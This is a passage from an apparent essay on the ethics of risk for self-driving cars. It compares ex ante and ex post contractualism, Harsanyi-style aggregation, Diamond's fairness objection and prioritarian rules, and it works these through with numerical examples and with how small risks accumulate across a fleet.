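An ex ante contractualist who goes by what we know must now let the person in the last box die, although only the glass has changed. The result also depends on the number of hostages. The 25 injuries add up to a loss of 12.5, against 10 for the death. With 19 people in the heavy boxes, the injuries would add up to only 9.5, and the contractualist would have to save the person in the last box instead. When everybody is equally ignorant of their position, comparing prospects gives the same ranking as adding up welfare. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating" and accepts it.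 Rüger objects that this is the kind of adding up contractualism was supposed to avoid.

Somebody is already in the last box, so shooting at it arguably isn't in everyone's interest. Rüger agrees, but points out that Frick can't make this objection, because the children who will die from vaccine 3* also already have the fatal trait. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is incompletely defined. "Zeta" and "the person in the last box" may be the same woman, but her prospects look different under each description. The paper favours a reading on which, roughly, an option must be better for everyone however we describe them. The principle would then no longer recommend shooting at the last box, because that is certainly worse for her when she is described as "the person in the last box".

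Frick also has an argument for giving priority to identified people. A miner is trapped, and the money for his rescue could instead lower the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. That would save two lives on average, but none of the others has a claim as strong as the trapped miner's, so Frick would rescue him. Rüger replies that the trapped miner has priority because his claim is the strongest, not because we know who he is. So the argument gives no reason to treat the two versions of Glass Box Villain differently. Frick thinks the argument goes too far when there are 1,000 other miners and the expected number of lives saved is twenty, and in that case he would bring in principles from outside contractualism.

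### Dust, Wheel and Guns

Nobody could name the children who would die from vaccine 2 or vaccine 3*, but for different reasons. With vaccine 3*, the facts already determine who will die, whereas with vaccine 2 it may still be a matter of chance. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) discusses three cases by Michael Otsuka that separate these reasons. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States. The government can stop it in a way that makes one known man in Florida, Bob Johnson, lose a leg. The alternative puts forty million Californians at risk instead.

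- In Dust, the alternative spreads a dust cloud over California. It will kill exactly one person, who has a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is.
- In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky drops one ball, which kills one Californian. Pure chance decides where it lands.
- In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian, and each has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing.

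In each case, as far as anyone knows, every Californian has a one in forty million risk of death, and the expected number of deaths is one. In Guns, however, the actual number isn't fixed in advance. There is a 63% chance of at least one death, a 26% chance of at least two and an 8% chance of at least three.

Otsuka would let Johnson lose his leg in both Dust and Wheel. An ex ante contractualist who judges risks by what we know would put California at risk in all three cases, because a one-in-forty-million chance of death gives someone a much weaker complaint than the certain loss of a leg.

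Steuwer distinguishes Dust from Wheel by appealing to the difference between epistemic and objective probability. Epistemic probability measures how confident we should be given what we know, while objective probability is a chance in the world that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Before a coin toss, heads has an objective probability of one half. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the probability of one half is only epistemic, because the outcome is settled and we just don't know it.

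In Dust, "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" already refers to one particular person, whose objective risk is 100%. That person has an undiscounted complaint before the government acts, even though nobody knows their name. In Wheel, no such person exists until the ball drops, and everyone's objective risk is one in forty million. Steuwer would therefore let Johnson lose his leg in Dust but allow the government to put California at risk in Wheel and Guns.

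Steuwer supports this by imagining that the president apologises to the victim beforehand. An apology to the Californian with the predisposition is addressed to one person, even though the president doesn't know their name. An apology to whoever the roulette ball will hit isn't yet addressed to anybody. Contractualists judge an act by whether it is justifiable to each person, and Steuwer argues that this depends on the person's situation, not their name.

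He also works out a rule that he thinks his ex post opponents should accept. In each possible outcome, we rank the Californians from worst off to best off. We then treat each place in the ranking as if the same person held it in every outcome, and multiply that person's complaint by the probability that whoever holds the place is harmed. In Guns, the worst-off Californian has 63% of a full complaint about dying, the second worst-off has 26% and the third has 8%. The table uses the earlier scale, on which death counts as a loss of 10, and assumes that losing a leg counts as a loss of 2, the same as a paralysed leg.

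| Case | Ex ante, by what we know | Ex ante, by objective chance | Worst-off Californian's ex post complaint | Johnson's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Risk California | Spare California | 10 | 2 |
| Wheel | Risk California | Risk California | 10 | 2 |
| Guns | Risk California | Risk California | 6.3 | 2 |

The ex post view therefore spares California in all three cases. The rule also lets the view handle harms that may not happen, which include almost all harms in traffic. Without such a rule, an ex post contractualist who counts only guaranteed harms would have to change the verdict on Wheel if there were a tiny chance that no ball would drop.

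But the rule makes Guns easier to justify than Wheel, although the expected number of deaths is the same. If we added up the complaints for every place in the ranking (63%, 26%, 8% and so on), the total would be one expected death in Guns, just as in Wheel. Contractualists don't want to add complaints this way, and Steuwer counts the resulting conflict against the ex post view.

### Luckless and doomed victims

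Steuwer thinks it matters whether a victim was luckless or doomed. He takes from John Broome the idea that someone who loses a lottery has less to complain about if they could have won.

Steuwer also uses a wartime story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it. Pilots at an Allied air base in the Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under a rejected plan, half of them would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed behind. The plan would have cut the expected deaths from 75 to 50 per hundred pilots, but it meant sending particular men to certain death. Steuwer changes the story so that all the pilots take off and nobody knows which planes carry the bombs. He finds this just as objectionable, because half the men are doomed before they leave. That seems less clear, since a pilot offered a 50% risk of death instead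 of 75% would have a strong reason to take it, even if somebody had already loaded the planes.

Steuwer's view has an awkward consequence for vaccines too. If a vaccine kills one person in a million through a random mutation, the deaths are a matter of chance, so each person's complaint is tiny. If it kills the same number through an unknown genetic predisposition, the victims were certain to die if vaccinated, so each has a full complaint. Steuwer accepts that we should treat these vaccines differently.

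The German commission's comparison with vaccination leaves open whether the victims' identity is merely unknown or not yet settled. In the original, *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (BMVI, 2017), their identity "noch nicht feststeht", which can mean either. The English version has "not yet known", which suggests the first meaning. On Steuwer's view, only the second would help the commission.

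Steuwer argues that people can be merely unlucky even if the laws of physics determine everything, because chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. A physicist who knew the exact force on a coin could predict how it would land, but people can't choose to toss it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. They can only choose to toss it, so at the level of the actions open to them, the outcome is a matter of chance. He thinks the same is true of most traffic deaths.

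### Deciding as if we knew

In their 2013 chapter *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give another argument against the ex ante Pareto principle. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger named Teresa treats them with one of two medicines. The first would leave both with considerably impaired sight, which has a value of 0.8 for each. The second would leave one child with perfect sight, worth 1, and the other with severely impaired sight, worth 0.65. Each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight, so the second medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for both, and the ex ante Pareto principle recommends it.

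Teresa, however, gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. She would choose the first medicine if she knew that Bill would be the unlucky one, and also if she knew it would be Adam. Since she can see this without knowing which of them it will be, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine now. Their principle is that if we would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, we should rank them that way before we know which state is actual.

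In Glass Box Villain, the principle clearly implies that the opaque glass should make no difference, because a contractualist who knew which hostage was in the last box would save that person, whoever it was. The principle also favours sparing California in Dust and Wheel, for anyone who would let Johnson lose a leg to save a named Californian.

The principle doesn't settle Guns, because there is a 37% chance that no gun fires, and if we knew that none would, we would spare Johnson. Strictly speaking, it doesn't even rule out vaccine 2, since there is an extremely small chance that all million children survive. It also doesn't apply to a single pass in the lane example. Moving over would be better in a pass where it spared the passenger and worse in one where it hit the cyclist, so full information wouldn't always favour the same position. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge this kind of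 limit, noting for instance that the principle doesn't apply if Adam is the only child.

Not everyone accepts the argument even where it applies. In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), Caspar Hare defends doing what is best in expectation for everyone. The most helpful reply is Steuwer's. He agrees that a person's consent counts for little if it depends on ignorance. In his example, a doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients with different diseases, without knowing who has which. Each patient's odds look the same, but she knows that whatever helps one will harm the other, so she shouldn't treat this as a gamble that both would accept. When the outcome depends on real chance, however, each person could know every fact about themselves and still want to take the gamble.

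This answers the worry about uninformed consent well, but it is less effective against the principle itself, which only requires Teresa to see that she would make the same choice however things turned out. An opponent of the principle has to argue that having had a chance changes the outcomes themselves. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this. If it is fairer for Bill to end up with poor sight after an equal chance of perfect sight, Teresa should include that fairness when she compares the outcomes, and it might justify the riskier medicine.

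### Better sensors and the choice not to look

A car with one camera may have only the general information that people sometimes step out from behind parked vans, while a car with better sensors may detect a particular child's feet under a van and brake. All of these theories would support braking, because the new information reveals a way to avoid the harm. The difficult cases arise when better sensors only show who will suffer a harm that the system had already counted, as in Rüger's restored database example. On his argument, and on that of Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, this information shouldn't change the decision.

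A car's planner has to track the pedestrian on the left by position and speed, and Steuwer's argument suggests that this description is enough to single them out, even without a name. The German commission's condition that nobody yet knows the victims therefore holds for programmers months before a crash, but may not hold in the last second, when the car has calculated whom each path would hit.

Whether this matters depends on which decision needs justifying. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) reject the view that we should program a machine to do whatever a human ought to do in its place, partly because not knowing who the victims will be can justify a choice at the programming stage, even though a person acting at the moment of the crash could not appeal to that ignorance. If they are right and only the programming needs justifying, better sensors in the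 car don't affect this argument, since the programmers know no more about who will be hurt.

Frick's decomposition test supports the opposite conclusion, because it asks whether each action is justifiable at the time someone performs it. Steuwer uses it against the plan for the pilots. A fair draw would give every pilot a real chance, but the commanders would still have to send out the losers afterwards. With an automated car, no human takes that second step. Someone who thinks the test applies only to human actions can therefore accept programming a car to do what they would forbid a driver to do. But that would let a company avoid a moral constraint by automating the final step, which is hard to accept if the victim is the same and the car has the same information a driver would have had.

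Steuwer's view also has an odd implication for very capable machines. He says a coin toss is a matter of chance because people can't choose its exact force. A sufficiently precise robot arm could, so the result would not be a matter of chance for the robot. Likewise, better prediction and control would turn some luckless victims of traffic into doomed ones, who have much stronger complaints. Two cars could then make the same manoeuvre with the same result, yet only the less capable one would have acted permissibly. More plausibly, the more capable car did wrong only if its abilities gave it a safer option that it failed to take.

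Designers can also choose not to find out whom a system will harm. If ignorance made an action permissible, a company could gain permission by leaving out a sensor or deleting a prediction. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that if Teresa can easily find out which child a medicine will harm, without sacrificing anything, she has to do so. If she doesn't, she can't defend her choice to Bill by saying that nobody knew. Frick's remark about justifiable limits covers only information that takes substantial resources to get.

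Getting information on the road always takes time. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a planner that delays braking that long to improve a prediction may do more harm than good. This justifies limiting computation time, but it doesn't make ignorance better in itself. A designer can check whether a planner's choices reflect a time limit or a preference for ignorance by replaying recorded scenes with the hidden facts filled in. If the planner would choose the same manoeuvre whichever person turned out to be at risk, it should also choose that manoeuvre when that person is unknown.

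Some information is still worth withholding from the crash calculation. Rule 9 forbids a car to choose between victims by age or gender, and the simplest way to comply is to leave those features out. But when a car can recognise a child near the kerb, there is good reason for it to slow down long before any crash is unavoidable, and the rule doesn't forbid using age in this way.

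## Formulas for combining many people's risks

After estimating everyone's risks, a planner has to rank its options. Software usually does this by giving each option a single score that combines the prospects of everyone the option affects. Economists have studied how to combine them since the 1950s, mostly for public policy, and have found that no formula has every property people want.

### Harsanyi's theorem

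Most of this work starts from a theorem that Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). For each person, we give each outcome a number called its utility, and we calculate expected utility as we did expected welfare in the vaccine example.

The theorem assumes that every person and society as a whole rank options by expected utility. It also assumes a Pareto principle, which Mongin and Pivato state in two parts in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. If everyone is indifferent between options A and B, so is society. If somebody prefers A and nobody prefers B, society prefers A. This principle is stronger than the ex ante Pareto principle in the vaccine debate, which applies only when an option is better for everyone.

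From these assumptions it follows that society's score for any option *p* must have the form

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where U₁(p) is the first person's expected utility, a₁ is a positive weight, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

By the Pareto principle, two options are equally good if each person's expected utility is the same under both, so society's score for an option can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a fair coin toss decides between two options, each person's expected utility for the toss is halfway between their expected utilities for the two options. Society also follows expected utility, so its score for the toss must be halfway between its scores for the two options. The same holds for coins with any bias, and only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant always behaves this way.

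The theorem therefore rules out any formula that gives extra weight to whoever has the worst prospects. Many people find this hard to accept, although each of the theorem's assumptions looks harmless.

Nothing so far makes the weights equal. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* therefore includes an impartiality axiom, which makes everyone's utility count the same. Equal weights also require a common scale for different people's utilities, because doubling one person's utilities and halving their weight leaves the formula unchanged.

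The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato show the problem that arises when they don't. Suppose a policy is worth 20 to A and −10 to B if an event happens, and the reverse if it doesn't. A thinks the event has a 60% chance and B thinks it has a 40% chance. Each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, so both prefer the policy to one that gives each of them nothing. They share this preference only because they disagree about how likely the event is, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity. When people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, Harsanyi's assumptions usually contradict one another. An automated planner can avoid the problem by using its own estimates for everybody, though it then overrules anyone who estimates the danger differently.

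### Diamond's coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's formula takes no account of fair chances. Suppose a prize is worth 4 to whoever gets it, and Ann and Bob have equal claims to it. We can give it to Ann, or we can toss a coin for it. The sum of expected utilities is 4 either way, so the formula ranks the options equally. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob "a fair shake". *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) uses the example of a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally.

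Most people share Diamond's judgement, but it conflicts with state dominance, which is essentially Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle that a ranking which holds in every state should also hold beforehand. It is equally good for Ann or Bob to get the kidney, so the toss leads to an equally good outcome however the coin lands. State dominance then implies that the toss is exactly as good as giving the kidney to one of them outright. Anyone who prefers the toss must either give up state dominance or deny that the outcomes are really the same.

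Adding a penalty for unequal outcomes to the formula isn't enough to capture a concern for fair chances. *Fairness risk preferences and independence impossibility theorems* shows that five leading economic models of fairness fail to reflect this concern when we extend them to lotteries by taking expected utilities. All five depend only on final outcomes, and tossing a coin for a good leads to a final outcome just as unequal as giving it to one person outright.

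The philosopher John Broome replies that the toss and the gift have different outcomes. If Bob loses a fair toss, he has still had a chance, and we can count that as part of how things turned out for him. Suppose having had the chance is worth 0.25. The toss then leads to (4, 0.25) or (0.25, 4), both of which total 4.25, so it is better than the gift without breaking any of Harsanyi's assumptions.

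Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this reply but point out that it leaves open exactly how to redescribe the outcomes, and whether we can do so without contradiction. The reply shows that Harsanyi's formula can accommodate fair chances, but there is no obvious way to measure the 0.25, so it doesn't help a programmer decide how much those chances should count.

Harsanyi argued instead that both Ann and Bob had a chance, because a "great lottery of life" had determined who would be Ann and who would be Bob before the gift went to Ann. But the same reasoning seems to imply that a draw rigged in favour of people called Ann would be as fair as an honest one.

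Bradley and Stefánsson also work out when a lottery is better than a gift if we drop state dominance and judge options by people's prospects. Suppose that either Ann or Bob can have $100 and that neither minds risk, so a half chance of getting it is worth $50 to each. Suppose also that society dislikes inequality and considers $100 for one and nothing for the other only as good as $30 for each. Tossing a coin for the money is then better than giving it to one of them, because the toss is worth $50 to each. If Ann and Bob disliked risk so much that a half chance was worth only $20 to each, the gift would be better. When both have the same attitude to risk, a lottery is better exactly when society is more averse to inequality than they are to risk.

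This is a problem for theories that represent caution by adjusting probabilities. In one example, a half chance of getting the kidney counts for only 0.5² = 0.25 of its value. Two half chances are then together worth only half a kidney, so tossing the coin seems wasteful. Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory in which a chance of something can be good in itself. This is close to Broome's idea but applies to people's attitudes to chances in general.

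### Four rules and four options

Diamond's objection is about chances, but Harsanyi's formula also doesn't account for inequality in outcomes, since (4, 0) and (2, 2) have the same total. Prioritarians give extra weight to worse-off people by applying a function *g* that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. Going from 0 to 1 raises the square root by 1, while going from 3 to 4 raises it by only 0.27.

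Under uncertainty, the result can depend on whether we apply this function to each person's expected utility or to their utility in each possible outcome. Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* adds a third option. In the formulas below, uᵢₛ is person *i*'s utility in state *s* (one way the world might turn out), pₛ is that state's probability and *n* is the number of people.

| Rule | Score of an option |
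|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Σᵢ Σₛ pₛ uᵢₛ |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | Σᵢ g(Σₛ pₛ uᵢₛ) |
| Ex post prioritarianism | Σₛ pₛ Σᵢ g(uᵢₛ) |
| Fleurbaey's expected equally distributed equivalent | Σₛ pₛ g⁻¹((1/n) Σᵢ g(uᵢₛ)) |

In the last formula, g⁻¹ is the inverse of *g*, so if *g* is the square root, g⁻¹ is squaring. For each state, the formula finds the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. For (4, 0), the average of the square roots is (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and 1² = 1, so an evaluator this averse to inequality would consider (4, 0) only as good as (1, 1). Fleurbaey's rule then averages these levels over the states.

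We can compare the rules by applying them to four options for Ann and Bob. Higher numbers are better, so 4 might mean unhurt and 0 dead. When an option involves chance, a fair coin decides the outcome.

| Option | Utilitarian sum | Ex ante | Ex post | Fleurbaey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure (4, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Coin flip: (4, 0) or (0, 4) | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared fate: (4, 4) or (0, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |
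| Sure (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 1.5 |

The utilitarian sum puts the three unequal or risky options level and ranks the sure (1.5, 1.5) last, since its total is only 3.

The ex ante rule matches Diamond's judgement. The coin flip gives Ann and Bob an expected utility of 2 each, so it scores 2 × √2 = 2.83, compared with 2 for favouring Ann. But the rule also ranks the coin flip above a sure (1.5, 1.5), which scores 2.45. The flip can only end in (4, 0) or (0, 4), each of which scores 2 when certain. So we would choose the coin flip knowing that, whichever way it landed, we would then wish we had chosen (1.5, 1.5).

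Fleurbaey illustrates this fault with climate change. Suppose there are only two possible scenarios, one in which people near the poles gain and people near the equator suffer, and one in which the reverse happens. Both leave the world much worse off than no climate change would. If each person's gains and losses balance out in expectation, the ex ante rule treats climate change as harmless, even though it is certain to lead to an outcome that the same rule ranks as much worse.

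The ex post rule doesn't have this problem, because it evaluates each outcome before taking the average. It ranks the sure (1.5, 1.5) above the coin flip. But it also ranks the sure option above the shared fate, by 2.45 to 2, although the shared fate gives both Ann and Bob a higher expected utility. Inequality can't explain this ranking, since Ann and Bob always fare equally in both options. The square root was supposed to express a concern for whoever is worse off, but here it only makes the collective choice more cautious than the one Ann and Bob would each make.

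Fleurbaey's rule ranks the shared fate first, the sure (1.5, 1.5) second, and the two unequal options last. When everyone fares equally in every state, the square root and the squaring cancel out, so the rule ranks options by people's own expected utility. When outcomes are unequal, the rule also accounts for the inequality. If one option scores higher than another in every state, the rule never ranks it lower.

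Fleurbaey proves that any rule without these two faults must have this general form, provided the rule also prefers one certain outcome to another when everyone is better off in the first. The proof replaces the distribution in each state with its equally distributed equivalent. By dominance, this makes essentially no difference to how good the option is. Within each state, everyone now fares equally well, so the option is like a gamble for a single person, and we should judge it by that person's expected utility. The form leaves open how much inequality matters, and the utilitarian sum is the special case where it doesn't matter.

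Fleurbaey's rule still violates the ex ante Pareto principle, because Ann and Bob would both prefer the coin flip to 1.5 for certain. He defends this with the same full-information argument as in Teresa's case, since whoever loses the coin flip would have preferred the 1.5. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico agree in *Inequality and Uncertainty* (2006), writing that policymakers "should focus on the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

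The rule also fails to satisfy Diamond, since the coin flip scores no better than giving everything to Ann. Fleurbaey accepts Broome's reply and assumes that the utilities already include any value in having had a fair chance. If that chance is worth 0.25 to the loser, each outcome of the coin flip becomes (4, 0.25), and its score rises from 1 to ((2 + 0.5)/2)² = 1.56. The coin flip then ranks above the certain outcome (1.5, 1.5). The square root gives so much weight to gains near zero that a small adjustment, which nobody knows how to measure, can change the ranking.

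Other economists have tried to combine the ex ante and ex post views. A rule proposed by Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler scores each option several times, with different weights for the people and states each time, and keeps the lowest score. With a set of weights that Mongin and Pivato use as an illustration, our four options would score 1.2, 1.6, 2 and 1.5. The coin flip (1.6) beats the gift to Ann (1.2), as Diamond wanted. But it also beats giving both people 1.5 for certain, which scores 1.5, even though each outcome of the flip would score only 1.2 if it were certain. The ex ante rule has the same fault, and so does any rule that treats Ann and Bob alike, depends only on how they fare, and prefers the coin flip to the gift.

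### People whom the decision does not affect

A practical drawback of Fleurbaey's rule is that we can no longer evaluate one group of people without knowing how everyone else is doing. Suppose Ann has to choose between a utility of 1.5 for certain and a coin flip between 4 and 0. If we count only Ann, the rule follows her expected utility and favours the coin flip, by 2 to 1.5. Now suppose we also count Bob, whose utility stays the same whatever Ann chooses.

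| Bob's utility | Ann takes the coin flip | Ann takes the sure 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.60 |

Under this rule, Ann should take the risk if Bob's utility is below about 1.24 but not if it is above that, even though the decision doesn't affect him. Under each of the other three rules, Bob's utility adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't change the ranking.

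The shared fate has the same problem. If we add two bystanders who will have a utility of 4 whatever happens, the shared fate scores 2.5 and giving Ann and Bob 1.5 each scores 2.6, so the gamble that both of them want is ranked below the option without it. The larger the number of well-off bystanders we count, the closer the rule comes to ranking options as ex post prioritarianism does. When a decision affects only a few people in a large city, the rule would therefore bring back the excessive caution that Fleurbaey wanted to avoid. A planner that used his rule could also choose a different path depending on whether it counted a pedestrian across the street whom none of its paths came near.

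Fleurbaey regards this as a serious challenge and shows that it goes deeper than his own rule. Suppose we accept that when some people take the same risk and nobody else is affected, we should go by the expected utility of those taking it. Consider three options:

- Calm: Ann and Bob each get 2 for certain.
- Solo: Ann gets 4.01 or 0.01 on a coin toss, and Bob gets 2.
- Together: both get 2.99 or both get 0.99 on a coin toss.

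Solo is better than Calm, because Ann expects 2.01 and Bob isn't affected. Calm is better than Together, because both people expect only 1.99 from Together, so Solo must be better than Together. But if the coin lands heads, Solo gives (4.01, 2) and Together gives (2.99, 2.99). If it lands tails, Solo gives (0.01, 2) and Together gives (0.99, 0.99). Anyone with a reasonable aversion to inequality prefers the equal distribution in both cases, so by dominance Together is at least as good as Solo. The only way to satisfy both principles is to stop caring about inequality. Fleurbaey proves that the two principles imply a weighted utilitarian sum, under assumptions much weaker than Harsanyi's.

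In real life, the people who face no risk are the dead, so the welfare of past generations could affect which risks we should take now. Fleurbaey thinks this is less absurd than it sounds, because it would mean trying not to let future people fall below the level of their ancestors, much as sustainability principles require. He also suggests leaving the dead out, and doubts that this would often lead to inconsistent plans in practice. His most general reply is that we learn something about the final distribution from the presence of unaffected people. If Bob is moderately well off, Ann's gamble may make her the worst-off person, while any gain would go to someone already better off than Bob.

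That reply works best for another family of rules he describes, which weight people by their rank. With two people, such a rule might count the worse-off person's utility three times and the better-off person's once, then divide by four. It gives the four options the same scores as the square root (1, 1, 2 and 1.5), but it overrules Ann less often. If Bob has 4, she can never end up better off than he is, and the rule allows her the coin flip, which scores 2.5 against 2.13 for the alternative. The rule can still stop her if Bob has 1.5, because the flip then determines which of them is worse off. This seems a more defensible reason for counting Bob, although we still have to decide whom to include.

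### The numbers that go into the formulas

All four rules need a utility for each outcome, and it isn't obvious where these numbers should come from. In Harsanyi's theorem they come from people's choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between a broken leg for certain and a 1% risk of death, we place the broken leg 1% of the way from full health to death.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that such numbers describe attitudes to risk and may not measure welfare. As Mongin and Pivato explain, if a set of utilities represents someone's preferences, so do the cubes of those utilities, since cubing doesn't change which option has the higher number. Expected utility theory uses one version because it makes the arithmetic simple, but that doesn't prove that this version measures how well the person's life goes. Mongin and Pivato think that further assumptions could justify reading the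 numbers as welfare, but that Harsanyi's own assumptions don't.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) show in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* that measuring welfare without looking at attitudes to risk leads to a contradiction. Suppose Carla and Dan rank all certain outcomes the same way, but Dan is more cautious. Carla is indifferent between breaking a leg for certain and some gamble between full health and death, while Dan would much rather have the broken leg. If attitudes to risk don't matter when nothing is uncertain, Carla and Dan are equally well off with a broken leg, in full health or dead. By dominance, they are then equally well off facing the gamble. Since the gamble is as good as the broken leg for Carla, it must be as good for Dan too, which contradicts his preference for the broken leg.

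We therefore have to give something up. We could let Dan's caution affect how bad we consider his broken leg, even after the injury has happened. We could abandon dominance and treat each gamble as equal to the certain outcome that the person finds equally good. Or we could stop respecting individual attitudes to risk. Using one severity scale for everyone in a car's software is an example of the third option, and it is probably hard to avoid because the car can't detect how cautious a passing cyclist is.

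### Whose safety counts for more

Even with the same utilities, the rules differ on whose safety is most worth improving. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) compares them by working out how much an option's score rises when one person's probability of survival, *p*, goes up slightly. The comparison includes ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which values safety by what people would pay for it. In the table, *u* is a person's utility if alive, *v* is their utility if dead (which may include the value of leaving money to others), and *U* is their expected utility. A prime marks a derivative, so *u*′ is the extra utility from a little more money.

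| Rule | Value of a small rise in survival probability | Higher for people already at high risk? | Higher for the wealthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | (u − v) / (p u′ + (1 − p) v′) | Yes | Yes |
| Utilitarian sum | u − v | No | Yes |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | g′(U) × (u − v) | Yes | Depends on the functions |
| Ex post prioritarianism | g(u) − g(v) | No | Depends on the functions |
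| Fleurbaey's rule (independent risks) | Depends on other people's risks too | Yes | Depends on the functions |

Cost-benefit analysis favours people at high risk because someone who will probably die soon has little use for money and will pay a lot for a slightly better chance of survival. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. Ex ante prioritarianism favours the same people because their prospects are worse, a reason closer to what most of us would call fairness.

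Hardly any of the rules value everyone's safety equally. Under the paper's standard assumptions, only ex post prioritarianism can do so, and only if its functions have particular shapes. The utilitarian sum does so if we assume instead that survival adds the same utility for rich and poor.

Baker and colleagues proposed the more direct solution of weighting each person's utility so that the differences cancel out. Adler and colleagues object that if we fix the weights in advance, swapping two people's positions can change the score, which should not happen under an impartial rule. If we let the weights vary with the policy, the rule may not score a policy higher for making people richer, even when every outcome is certain.

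In practice, governments mostly use one value for everybody. Adler and colleagues mention a case in which officials refused to use a higher value for airline passengers, even though the passengers were wealthier and would have paid for the safety measures and benefited from them. Software that has no data on people's wealth does much the same. If it gives everyone the same utilities for life and death, wealth no longer matters, and the formulas differ only in whether they favour people already at high risk.

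With a utility of 4 for being alive and 0 for being dead, the utilitarian sum and ex post prioritarianism both give an increase in survival probability the same value for everyone. Under the ex ante rule with the square root, the marginal value of a person's survival probability p is 1/√p, so an extra percentage point counts twice as much for someone with a 25% chance of survival as for someone who is almost certain to live.

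This can change the decision in Frick's trapped miner case. The utilitarian sum favours reducing the risk for the 100 other miners, by 8 to 4. The ex ante rule also favours them, but only by 2.02 to 2. With a cube root instead of the square root, which gives still more priority to people with poor prospects, the rule favours saving the trapped miner, by 1.59 to 1.07. Adler and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis and ex ante prioritarianism both favour identified victims in this way, while the utilitarian sum and ex post prioritarianism don't.

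In ordinary traffic, however, everyone's chance of surviving the next few seconds is far above 25%. In the lane example, the cyclist and the passenger both have an expected utility of almost exactly 4 even if the car moves over, and their weights under the ex ante rule differ by about one part in nine million. The car therefore moves towards the cyclist under this rule, as it does under the utilitarian sum.

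The ex post rule gives a different answer even for such small risks, because it depends on how badly off a collision would leave someone. On the same scale, an injury with a severity of 0.8 leaves the cyclist with a utility of 0.8, and one with a severity of 0.3 leaves the passenger with 2.8. The square roots of their utilities fall by 1.11 and 0.33 respectively. Over ten million passes, the total loss is 5.28 if the car stays in the centre and 5.40 if it moves over, so it should stay in the centre. Fleurbaey's rule gives the same result by a narrow margin if we count only these two people.

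The ex post rule protects cyclists because they suffer worse injuries, and it would still protect them if they were hit less often than passengers. A designer who also wants to count the cyclist's greater probability of being hit can't do so by applying ex ante prioritarianism to a single pass. The designer would have to apply the extra weight to the size of the risk itself, or add up each person's risks over many journeys before comparing their prospects.

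## How small risks add up: repetition, correlation and mass accidents

Suppose a self-driving car has a one in 100 million chance of killing someone each time it passes them in the street. Since death has a severity of 1, this probability is also the person's risk. Hardly anyone would think about such a risk before crossing a road. But if a fleet has a billion of these encounters, we should expect ten deaths.

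If each encounter has a probability *p* of being fatal and the encounters are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* encounters kills somebody is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Here 1 − p is the chance that one encounter ends safely, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n do. With a billion encounters, the chance that nobody dies is about 0.005%. The company could truthfully tell each person that an encounter carries a risk of one in 100 million, while being practically certain that its cars will kill someone.

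Each person's risk depends on how many encounters they have, which can't be worked out from the expected total. If ten million people share the billion encounters equally, each has a hundred, and a total risk of about one in a million. If only the 10,000 people who live around the company's depot are involved, each has 100,000 encounters, or roughly thirty a day for nine years. By the same formula, each resident's risk is then about one in 1,000. The expected number of deaths is about ten in both cases.

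Adding up each person's risks over many journeys makes little difference to ex ante prioritarianism. With the square root as the priority function, an improvement in a depot resident's chance of survival counts only about 0.05% more than the same improvement for someone in the larger group. Adding up the risks makes a big difference to a contractualist who compares ex ante complaints, because each resident's complaint is a thousand times stronger.

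In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar doubts that concentration matters so much. He imagines two terrorist attacks, one in an airport lounge and one in a subway station. More people pass through the station, so each person there runs a smaller risk, but each attack would kill 100 people on average. He thinks the risk you should accept to prevent an attack depends much more on those 100 expected deaths than on how many people share the danger. That seems right for a rescuer who faces the choice once. But the depot's neighbours can also complain that the company keeps sending its cars past the same houses.

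### One act or a whole policy

Individual drivers also impose tiny risks on strangers for trivial reasons. Lazar's examples include driving to the shop for popcorn and taking a painkiller that has a small chance of making a driver dizzy. Almost everybody thinks these acts are permissible. But if enough people do them for long enough, somebody will die as a result.

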